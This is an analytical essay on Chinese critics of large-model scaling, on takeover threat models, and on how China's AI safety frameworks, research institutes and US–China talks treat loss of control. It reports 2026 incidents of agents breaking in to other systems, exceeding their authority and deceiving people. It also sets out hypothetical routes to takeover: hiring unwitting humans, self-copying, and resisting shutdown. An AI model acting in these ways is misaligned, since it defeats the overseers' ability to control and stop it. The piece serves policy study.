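AISI contained the incident within about an hour of its first alert, although the behaviour had begun three days earlier. The agents never tried to break out of their isolated environment. AISI adds that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

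### What takeover would require beyond this

In both incidents, AI systems that many scientists would not call general acted outside their authority, but they did not remain beyond human control once people noticed. To hold lasting power, a system would have to keep running while governments and companies tried to shut it down. It would need computers, electricity and people's cooperation, and have to deal with countermeasures it had never seen, perhaps for years.

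This is the best case for the first premise, because such a project seems to require a wide range of abilities. The weaknesses that Zhu and others identify would matter a great deal, because an agent that makes mistakes on long tasks would give people many chances to catch it, and one with no physical skill could not stop someone from pulling out a cable.

Still, takeover might require a narrower range of abilities than general AI does. Weakness outside computing would make it harder but not rule it out. A system would not need to be able to raise a child or write a good novel. Banks, factories and power grids all depend on computers, and a system that was outstanding at software and persuasion could get people to do physical work for it. For example, it might pay an electrician to repair a generator without the electrician knowing who the customer was. Nobody knows how well this would work,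 since the electrician might tell someone or the bank might freeze the account.

Severe loss of control could also occur without a takeover. The agents in Zhang Yaqin's warning about power grids, for example, could cause a catastrophe even if they had no use for power over humanity.

### Whether another design could succeed

Chinese critics of large models give the third premise little support, because many of them criticise one approach in order to recommend another. For example, Wang Xiaoyang and Ma Xun, philosophers at Xiamen University, argue in *From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society* that general AI of the ChatGPT type is impossible in principle. But they also argue that AI could have features of consciousness, because a state is conscious because of the role it plays, and different materials can play the same role. They then consider the risks of a society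 in which humans and AI are both intelligent, and how the two might live together peacefully.

In *Reflections on the Continuum Theory of Artificial Intelligence and an Ontological Analysis* (2025), the philosopher Yang Qingfeng of Fudan University questions whether there is a continuous path to superintelligence. He compares the development of AI to a rock with fissures that have not yet broken it apart. He thinks there are breaks between narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence, for instance where a tool becomes an agent. If so, better tools would not turn into a superintelligence simply by improving, which may seem reassuring.

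Yang does not draw that conclusion. He argues that people should treat superintelligence as real, not as a product of imagination or anxiety, though he doesn't try to prove that it is feasible. He suggests it might take the form of a group, and cites Yoshua Bengio's warning that agents conspiring with one another could become the greatest source of risk. The Hugging Face agents were a crude version of such a group, but OpenAI says they were "not a perfectly coherent intelligence" and often got in one another's way. Yang has examined possible defences in *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures* (2025).

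If Yang is right about the breaks, they might even make the danger harder to foresee, since steady progress with tools would be little help in predicting when a new kind of agent will appear. ShanghaiTech University's *从 AGI 到 ASI* (2026) ("From AGI to ASI"), which draws on research by Google DeepMind, considers a series of AI-driven advances more likely than one sudden explosion of intelligence. It expects data shortages, energy limits and the difficulty of abstract thought to slow progress. A gradual process would give people more chances to notice and correct mistakes. But neither view implies that only scaled-up large models could become dangerous.

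Zhu's own programme is the clearest problem for the third premise. He wants to build an agent with its own goals, which are supposedly among the things that takeover requires and large models lack.

Zhu can reply that designers would build the agent's values in as explicit functions that people can inspect, and that the agent would set itself only tasks that served those values. If this worked, an agent with its own goals could be safer than a large model without any, so meeting his criteria would not in itself make an agent dangerous.

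The reply depends on the designers getting the functions right. In BIGAI's test with the crying baby, they might give the agent a strong aversion to crying. The agent could then stop the crying by fetching a toy or by giving the baby a sedative. The designers could add a rule against sedatives, but an agent that can handle unlimited tasks will meet situations they never thought of. Wang would add that the agent's goals would change as it learned.

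Other developers could also use Zhu's architecture with different values. An army, for example, might want an agent that prioritizes winning. So even if Zhu built a safe agent, his success could make it easier for someone else to build an unsafe one.

### A worked example

Some invented numbers can show how much someone's estimate of the danger should change when they reject scaling. Suppose a person thinks that there are three ways people could lose control of AI in the next few decades. She gives a 5 per cent chance to large models becoming general through scaling, 1 per cent to another design and 1 per cent to agents that are not general. The total is about 7 per cent. (If the three are independent, the exact figure is 1 − 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.99, or 6.9 per cent, because more than one could happen.)

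She then reads Zhu and becomes convinced that scaling will never produce general AI. Only the first number disappears. If Zhu also convinces her that another design is likely to succeed, she may raise the second number to 3 per cent:

| Her view | Scaled models | Another design | Agents that are not general | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reading Zhu | 5% | 1% | 1% | 7% |
| Scaling will fail | 0% | 1% | 1% | 2% |
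| Scaling will fail and another design will probably succeed | 0% | 3% | 1% | 4% |

In this example, rejecting scaling cuts the risk by more than two thirds in the second row and by nearly half in the third. But a 2 per cent chance of losing control of AI would still justify a good deal of work to prevent it.

The first number falls to zero only if she is certain that scaling won't produce general AI. Suppose her original 5 per cent came from a 50 per cent chance that scaling would produce general AI and a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it did. If Zhu persuades her to lower the first chance from 50 to 10 per cent, her 5 per cent falls to 1 per cent, and the totals become 3 and 5 per cent instead of 2 and 4.

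The third number may change as well. Companies that believe their agents are too limited to be dangerous may give them more access and watch them less closely, which would raise it. The incidents of 2026 are also a reason to raise it, because agents broke rules and deceived people without being told to. But people stopped the agents quickly after noticing, which is a reason not to raise it very far.

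Changing the definition of general AI does not reduce the total danger. People who think the model behind the Hugging Face attack was on its way to becoming general will count the danger from its successors in the first column, while those who think it was a narrow system with good computer skills will count the same danger in the third.

If the second and third numbers were each only 0.01 per cent, almost all the danger would come from scaled models, and the critics' view of scaling, if correct, would remove nearly all of it. But anyone who believes the numbers are that low needs separate reasons to think that other designs will fail or be safe, and that people will always be able to stop agents that are not general.

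## What the dismissal of large models changed in Chinese safety policy and research

The critics' influence is fairly easy to see in research plans, where Chinese officials adopted some of what the critics recommended, but much harder to find in safety policy. If officials had concluded from the critics' arguments that large models are not dangerous, their policy documents would probably leave out loss of control or put it off until somebody builds general AI.

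### Public support for other paths

On 30 May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release, Beijing's city government issued measures on general AI. Hannas and colleagues describe a section with five items, four of which support large models through work on algorithms, training data, evaluation, and basic software and hardware. The fifth calls for "new paths" (新路径) to general AI, including embodied and brain-inspired AI, with a unified theory, testing standards and programming languages.

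This list closely resembles the work of BIGAI, which has its own theory of agents, the Tong Test and the programming language TongPL. Zhu Songchun or his colleagues may well have contributed to it, though the resemblance doesn't prove that they did. But the measures also refer to "large models and other general artificial intelligence technology systems", so the city backed Zhu's approach without accepting his reason for it, which is that large models don't belong in that category.

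In March 2024 Wu Zhaohui, a vice-president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and former vice-minister of science, said that China must "explore the development of GAI in multiple ways". He gave embodied AI, groups of cooperating systems, and hybrids of human and machine intelligence as examples, and expected large and small models to work together. A month later, Beijing's Haidian District issued a three-year plan for embodied AI, including humanoid robots that replicate functions of the brain. More than 90 of the district's 1,300 AI companies were developing large models at the time. Officials could have supported the plan even if they expected those companies to succeed, either as insurance or because robots are useful.

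Zhu's approach has also had support outside Beijing. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes an institute that Peking University set up in Wuhan in November 2022, with Zhu as chief scientist. Its "social simulator" represents a city's inhabitants as interacting agents, so that officials can explore the long-term effects of a decision before they make it. The developers hope that AI will become more general by learning from this human activity. In January 2025 the National Natural Science Foundation included realistic multi-agent simulations in its guide for general AI research. Hannas, Chang and Chou take this as confirmation that the state backs the simulator, although the passage they quote doesn't name the project. Large models still receive a significant part of China's AI investment, and a computing centre in the same development zone hosts one, Zidong Taichu,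 with a claimed 100 billion parameters.

This support may have affected safety research too. According to Hannas and colleagues, the government sponsors work on giving AI "values", partly to make it safe and partly to make it reflect the needs of the people and the state. But research on values cannot replace research on how to stop a system, because an agent can have the values its sponsors want and still be hard to control. An agent that strongly valued social stability, for example, might resist an official who wanted to switch it off during a riot.

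### How official texts describe loss of control

*Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), finds no established definition in Chinese literature of 失控, "loss of control", as applied to AI. The word can mean that a system doesn't work as people intended, as when a self-driving car swerves into a wall, or that people can no longer manage it, as when nobody can shut a program down.

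*AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)*, issued in September 2024 by TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, covers both meanings of loss of control. A passage on finance, energy and traffic mentions "loss of control caused by improper use or external attacks". The last risk in the framework's list is takeover, described as "AI becoming uncontrollable in the future". The committee imagines AI acquiring outside resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware, seeking power and "attempting to seize control from humans". This passage doesn't mention general AI or give a date.

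Version 2.0 followed in September 2025. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), a China Daily article, quotes its warning that AI might make sudden "leaps" in intelligence and create "risks of vying with humanity for control". This ties takeover more closely to a large advance in intelligence than the first version did. But the drafters write only that such a leap "cannot be excluded", so their concern does not depend on general AI being near. Someone who fully accepted Zhu's argument could rule out such a leap, at least for large models. The drafters seem more impressed by these models than Zhu is, since their preface cites the arrival of powerful reasoning models as one reason for the update.

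The drafters also wrote more about remedies. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that a new appendix begins with human control and requires that "humans retain the final decision-making authority". For extreme situations, the drafters suggest circuit breakers and "one-click control". These would work only if people knew something was wrong, and OpenAI's staff did not know for much of the Hugging Face incident. Version 2.0 grades AI systems by their intelligence, purpose and scale of use, so a system of modest intelligence could presumably still get a high grade if it ran a power grid.

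Version 2.0 also uses "loss of control" to refer to knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The fear is that terrorists will learn from AI how to make them. Counting how often the phrase occurs would therefore exaggerate official concern about AI that escapes its operators.

The *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) published in July, contains neither "loss of control" nor "general AI". It does call for "safety and controllability". One of its 13 points is about safety and calls for risk assessment, testing, emergency response and more interpretable systems, all of which would also help to prevent loss of control. The plan is mainly an invitation to other countries to develop AI together, so there was a diplomatic reason to leave out takeover. Seven weeks later, TC260 published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework,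 which warns about takeover.

The word "controllable" (可控) can be misread. The planners in Wuhan said they wanted general AI that was "autonomously controllable" (自主可控), a stock phrase that usually describes technology China can run without depending on foreign suppliers.

### Binding rules have come more slowly

Neither version of the framework is legally binding. The State Council included a draft AI law in its legislative plan for 2023. But Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* notes that by September 2025 the Cyberspace Administration, the main regulator, was in no hurry to add binding laws to its rules on generative AI and preferred to have TC260 update the framework every year. Legal scholars can want restraint in legislation without thinking large models are harmless, as Sun Xiaoxia's warning against "risk anxiety" shows.

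China can turn voluntary guidance into technical standards quickly. Sheehan and Singer point out that TC260 drafted a plan for the standards needed to implement version 1.0 of the framework within four months, and that rules on labelling AI-generated content were in force by the following autumn. They add that China has made binding AI rules mainly to control politically sensitive content. The framework also covers nearly 30 risks besides loss of control.

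In one case, concern about long-term risks seems to have weakened as a document gained authority. According to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a review of government-linked Chinese bodies that work on AI safety, an early draft of a standard for generative AI mentioned "long-term risks", including deception by AI and the production of biological weapons. The first draft of a more authoritative national standard left them out. The drafters may have thought these risks were remote, or they may not have known how companies could test for them. The review does not connect the omission to doubts about large models.

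In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for a comprehensive system to control AI risks. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) notes that technology was outpacing existing laws. Reports differ on what worried Chen. The Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026) describes his article as a warning that runaway AI could threaten the Communist Party's control. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), a Bloomberg report, presents it as mostly about hostile people using AI for propaganda, spying and cyberattacks. Digi24's *Șeful spionilor chinezi avertizează că IA poate fi o amenințare directă*, which relays a New York Times article, agrees with Bloomberg and contrasts Chen's concerns with American fears of AI escaping human control.

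The second reading has more detailed support. Chen named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as examples of new cyber threats. He evidently thinks large models are capable enough to be dangerous, but he sees the danger as coming mainly from the people who use them.

### From "almost theoretical" to an incident channel

Chinese officials came closest to dismissing loss of control at talks with the United States in Switzerland in 2024. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) cites four people who attended and said the Chinese side treated American worries about runaway AI as academic, almost theoretical. The Chinese side quickly turned to American export controls. Earlier that year, Zhu had compared large models to climbing Everest, so his view could have spread to the delegation by then.

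However, Jake Sullivan, the American national security adviser at the time, offers a simpler explanation. He says Chinese officials naturally regard any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". If so, a delegate who was privately worried about AI would have had a reason not to say so, because the Americans might use the admission to argue for more limits on China. Even so, in November 2024 both countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

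By 2026 the Chinese position had changed. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in the Los Angeles Times, says that Xi Jinping named technological loss of control as a risk in a July speech and that China is watching runaway AI incidents in America "very closely". He also thinks China has become more willing to discuss an agreement as it appears to fall behind, so its interest in talks may not be entirely about safety.

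In late September the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold what the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a meeting due by November, Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. They also agreed to set up a channel for reporting dangerous incidents. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that they could use it if an AI agent gains unauthorised access to computers in either country. Chan gives the example of an accidental cyberattack by AI that shuts down a hospital. Neither event would require superintelligence, and agents had already broken into other organisations' computers that summer. Triolo points out that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents.

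A further agreement is less certain. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

### Institutions that study the risks of large models

While the state was funding other paths, several Chinese institutions worked directly on the dangers of large models. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed institute, exists mainly to support the AI industry and advance the technology, but *Chinese AISI Counterparts* identifies it as one of the most promising Chinese partners for foreign safety institutes. Its researchers built SALAD-Bench, which tests whether models produce toxic content, help with weapons or manipulate people. They also study groups of agents by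 checking whether the models show the "dark triad" of personality traits (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy).

The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, is a prominent Chinese voice on severe AI risks, including loss of control. His colleague Wang Yingchun wrote in a commentary on the Cyberspace Administration's website that the aim of version 2.0 had grown from preventing risks to keeping technology under human control, and that it should protect, among other things, humanity's long-term survival. Since the regulator was publishing commentary like this, it would be hard to argue that the critics of large models had persuaded the whole research establishment to worry less about these risks.

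CAICT, a think tank within the industry ministry, tests models' answers for "anti-human inclinations" and appeals for rights. These tests are limited because a model can give friendly answers and still break rules when it acts as an agent. In March 2024 CAICT and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, began collecting examples of good practice in managing the risks of advanced models. At Fudan University, Dai Jiarun, who worked on the self-replication experiments, co-founded the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab to build independent tests. South China Morning Post's *What a visit to China's AI labs reveals* (2026) reports his view that risk depends on what a model can do, what it costs to run and what access people give it, factors that apply whether or not the model is called general.

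In July 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, the Tsinghua computer scientist Andrew Yao and others signed a statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Shanghai. They warned that some existing systems could already undermine their developers' attempts to control them, and called for international red lines that countries could verify. The statement doesn't bind the Chinese government, but it shows that leading scientists in China were worried about present models as well as future general AI.

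That year Chinese experts also launched the China AI Safety and Development Association. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) call the launch a pivotal moment for the governance of advanced AI in China. Geopolitechs, however, expected a newer international organisation to replace the association as China's main body for AI safety.

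### Does defining the risk mean inventing it?

In the China Daily article *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, Dong (2025) asks why, if AI threatens everyone's survival, governments sign declarations about it and then go back to competing. Dong answers that they are also competing over what counts as the risk. A nuclear weapon has measurable effects, such as blast and radiation, but nobody can yet prove whether the greatest danger from AI is unemployment, discrimination or takeover. Each country and company can therefore emphasise the danger that suits it.

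America's talk of existential risk from the most advanced models, for example, makes its companies look like both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it. Europe emphasises ethics, which suits its experience as a regulator. Dong applies the same analysis to China, whose description of AI safety as a "global public good" challenges Western dominance. Whoever gets their definition accepted as the scientific consensus gains power over technology and markets.

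Zhu makes a similar argument about an American narrative and uses it to play down the risk of extinction. Dong does not use the argument this way, and writes that "acknowledging construction doesn't mean denying reality". Dong thinks technical research, contingency plans and practical safeguards remain essential however people define the risks.

Dong exaggerates in claiming that people construct stories about risk first and deduce the technical threats afterwards. Hugging Face was investigating a real break-in before anyone knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. Dong also wants countries to try different forms of governance and learn from one another instead of seeking a single worldwide framework. This makes sense for rules about AI in schools, where a country can correct a bad policy later. But if an AI system could copy itself across borders and resist shutdown, one country's failed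 experiment could harm all the others. An incident channel avoids part of this problem because two governments can warn each other about a rogue agent without agreeing on which AI risk is greatest.

### Influence or coincidence?

China would have had reasons to look for other paths to general AI even if nobody had dismissed large models. Hannas, Chang and Chou trace the Chinese association between neuroscience and AI to 2014, and say Beijing scientists proposed embodiment as a route to general AI as early as 2021. American restrictions on advanced chips also make methods that need less computing power more attractive. Still, given the wording of Beijing's 2023 measures and Zhu's role in Wuhan, the dismissal of large models probably had some influence on research policy.

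The evidence that the critics influenced official concern about loss of control is weaker. In the statements described above, officials never cite the limits of large models as a reason to worry less. TC260 gave more attention to loss of control between 2024 and 2025, when Zhu was at least as prominent as before. The critics would not all have pushed officials to worry less, since Zeng Yi and Zhang Yaqin were calling for stronger safeguards.

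Where concern has been limited, economic priorities are a large part of the reason. The government wants to spread AI across the economy through its "AI+" plan, and Sheehan and Singer note that it hopes AI will help with deflation and an ageing population. They judge that it gives development more weight than risk. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) ("Research report on AI safety governance") describes safety as a core to embed in a "flywheel" of development. An official with these priorities might resist costly safety rules even if he expected large models to become general AI next year.

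Rivalry with the United States gives officials another reason to distrust warnings. In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and stronger controls on chip exports to China. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War manual", according to Exame's *Chefe de espionagem da China alerta que IA pode ameaçar segurança política* (2026). China's foreign ministry accused Washington of "fearmongering". Both criticized American motives and made no claim about what large models can do.

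Officials might have acted sooner if fewer eminent scientists had dismissed large models. Accounts differ on how much officials listen to scholars. According to Geopolitechs, many academic debates have little effect on policy, while Yao Xu of Fudan told the South China Morning Post that policymakers actively consult experts before drafting rules. If Yao is right, the critics may have exerted some of their influence in private. Better evidence would be a record of an official rejecting a safety measure because an adviser had said that large models could never become general AI.
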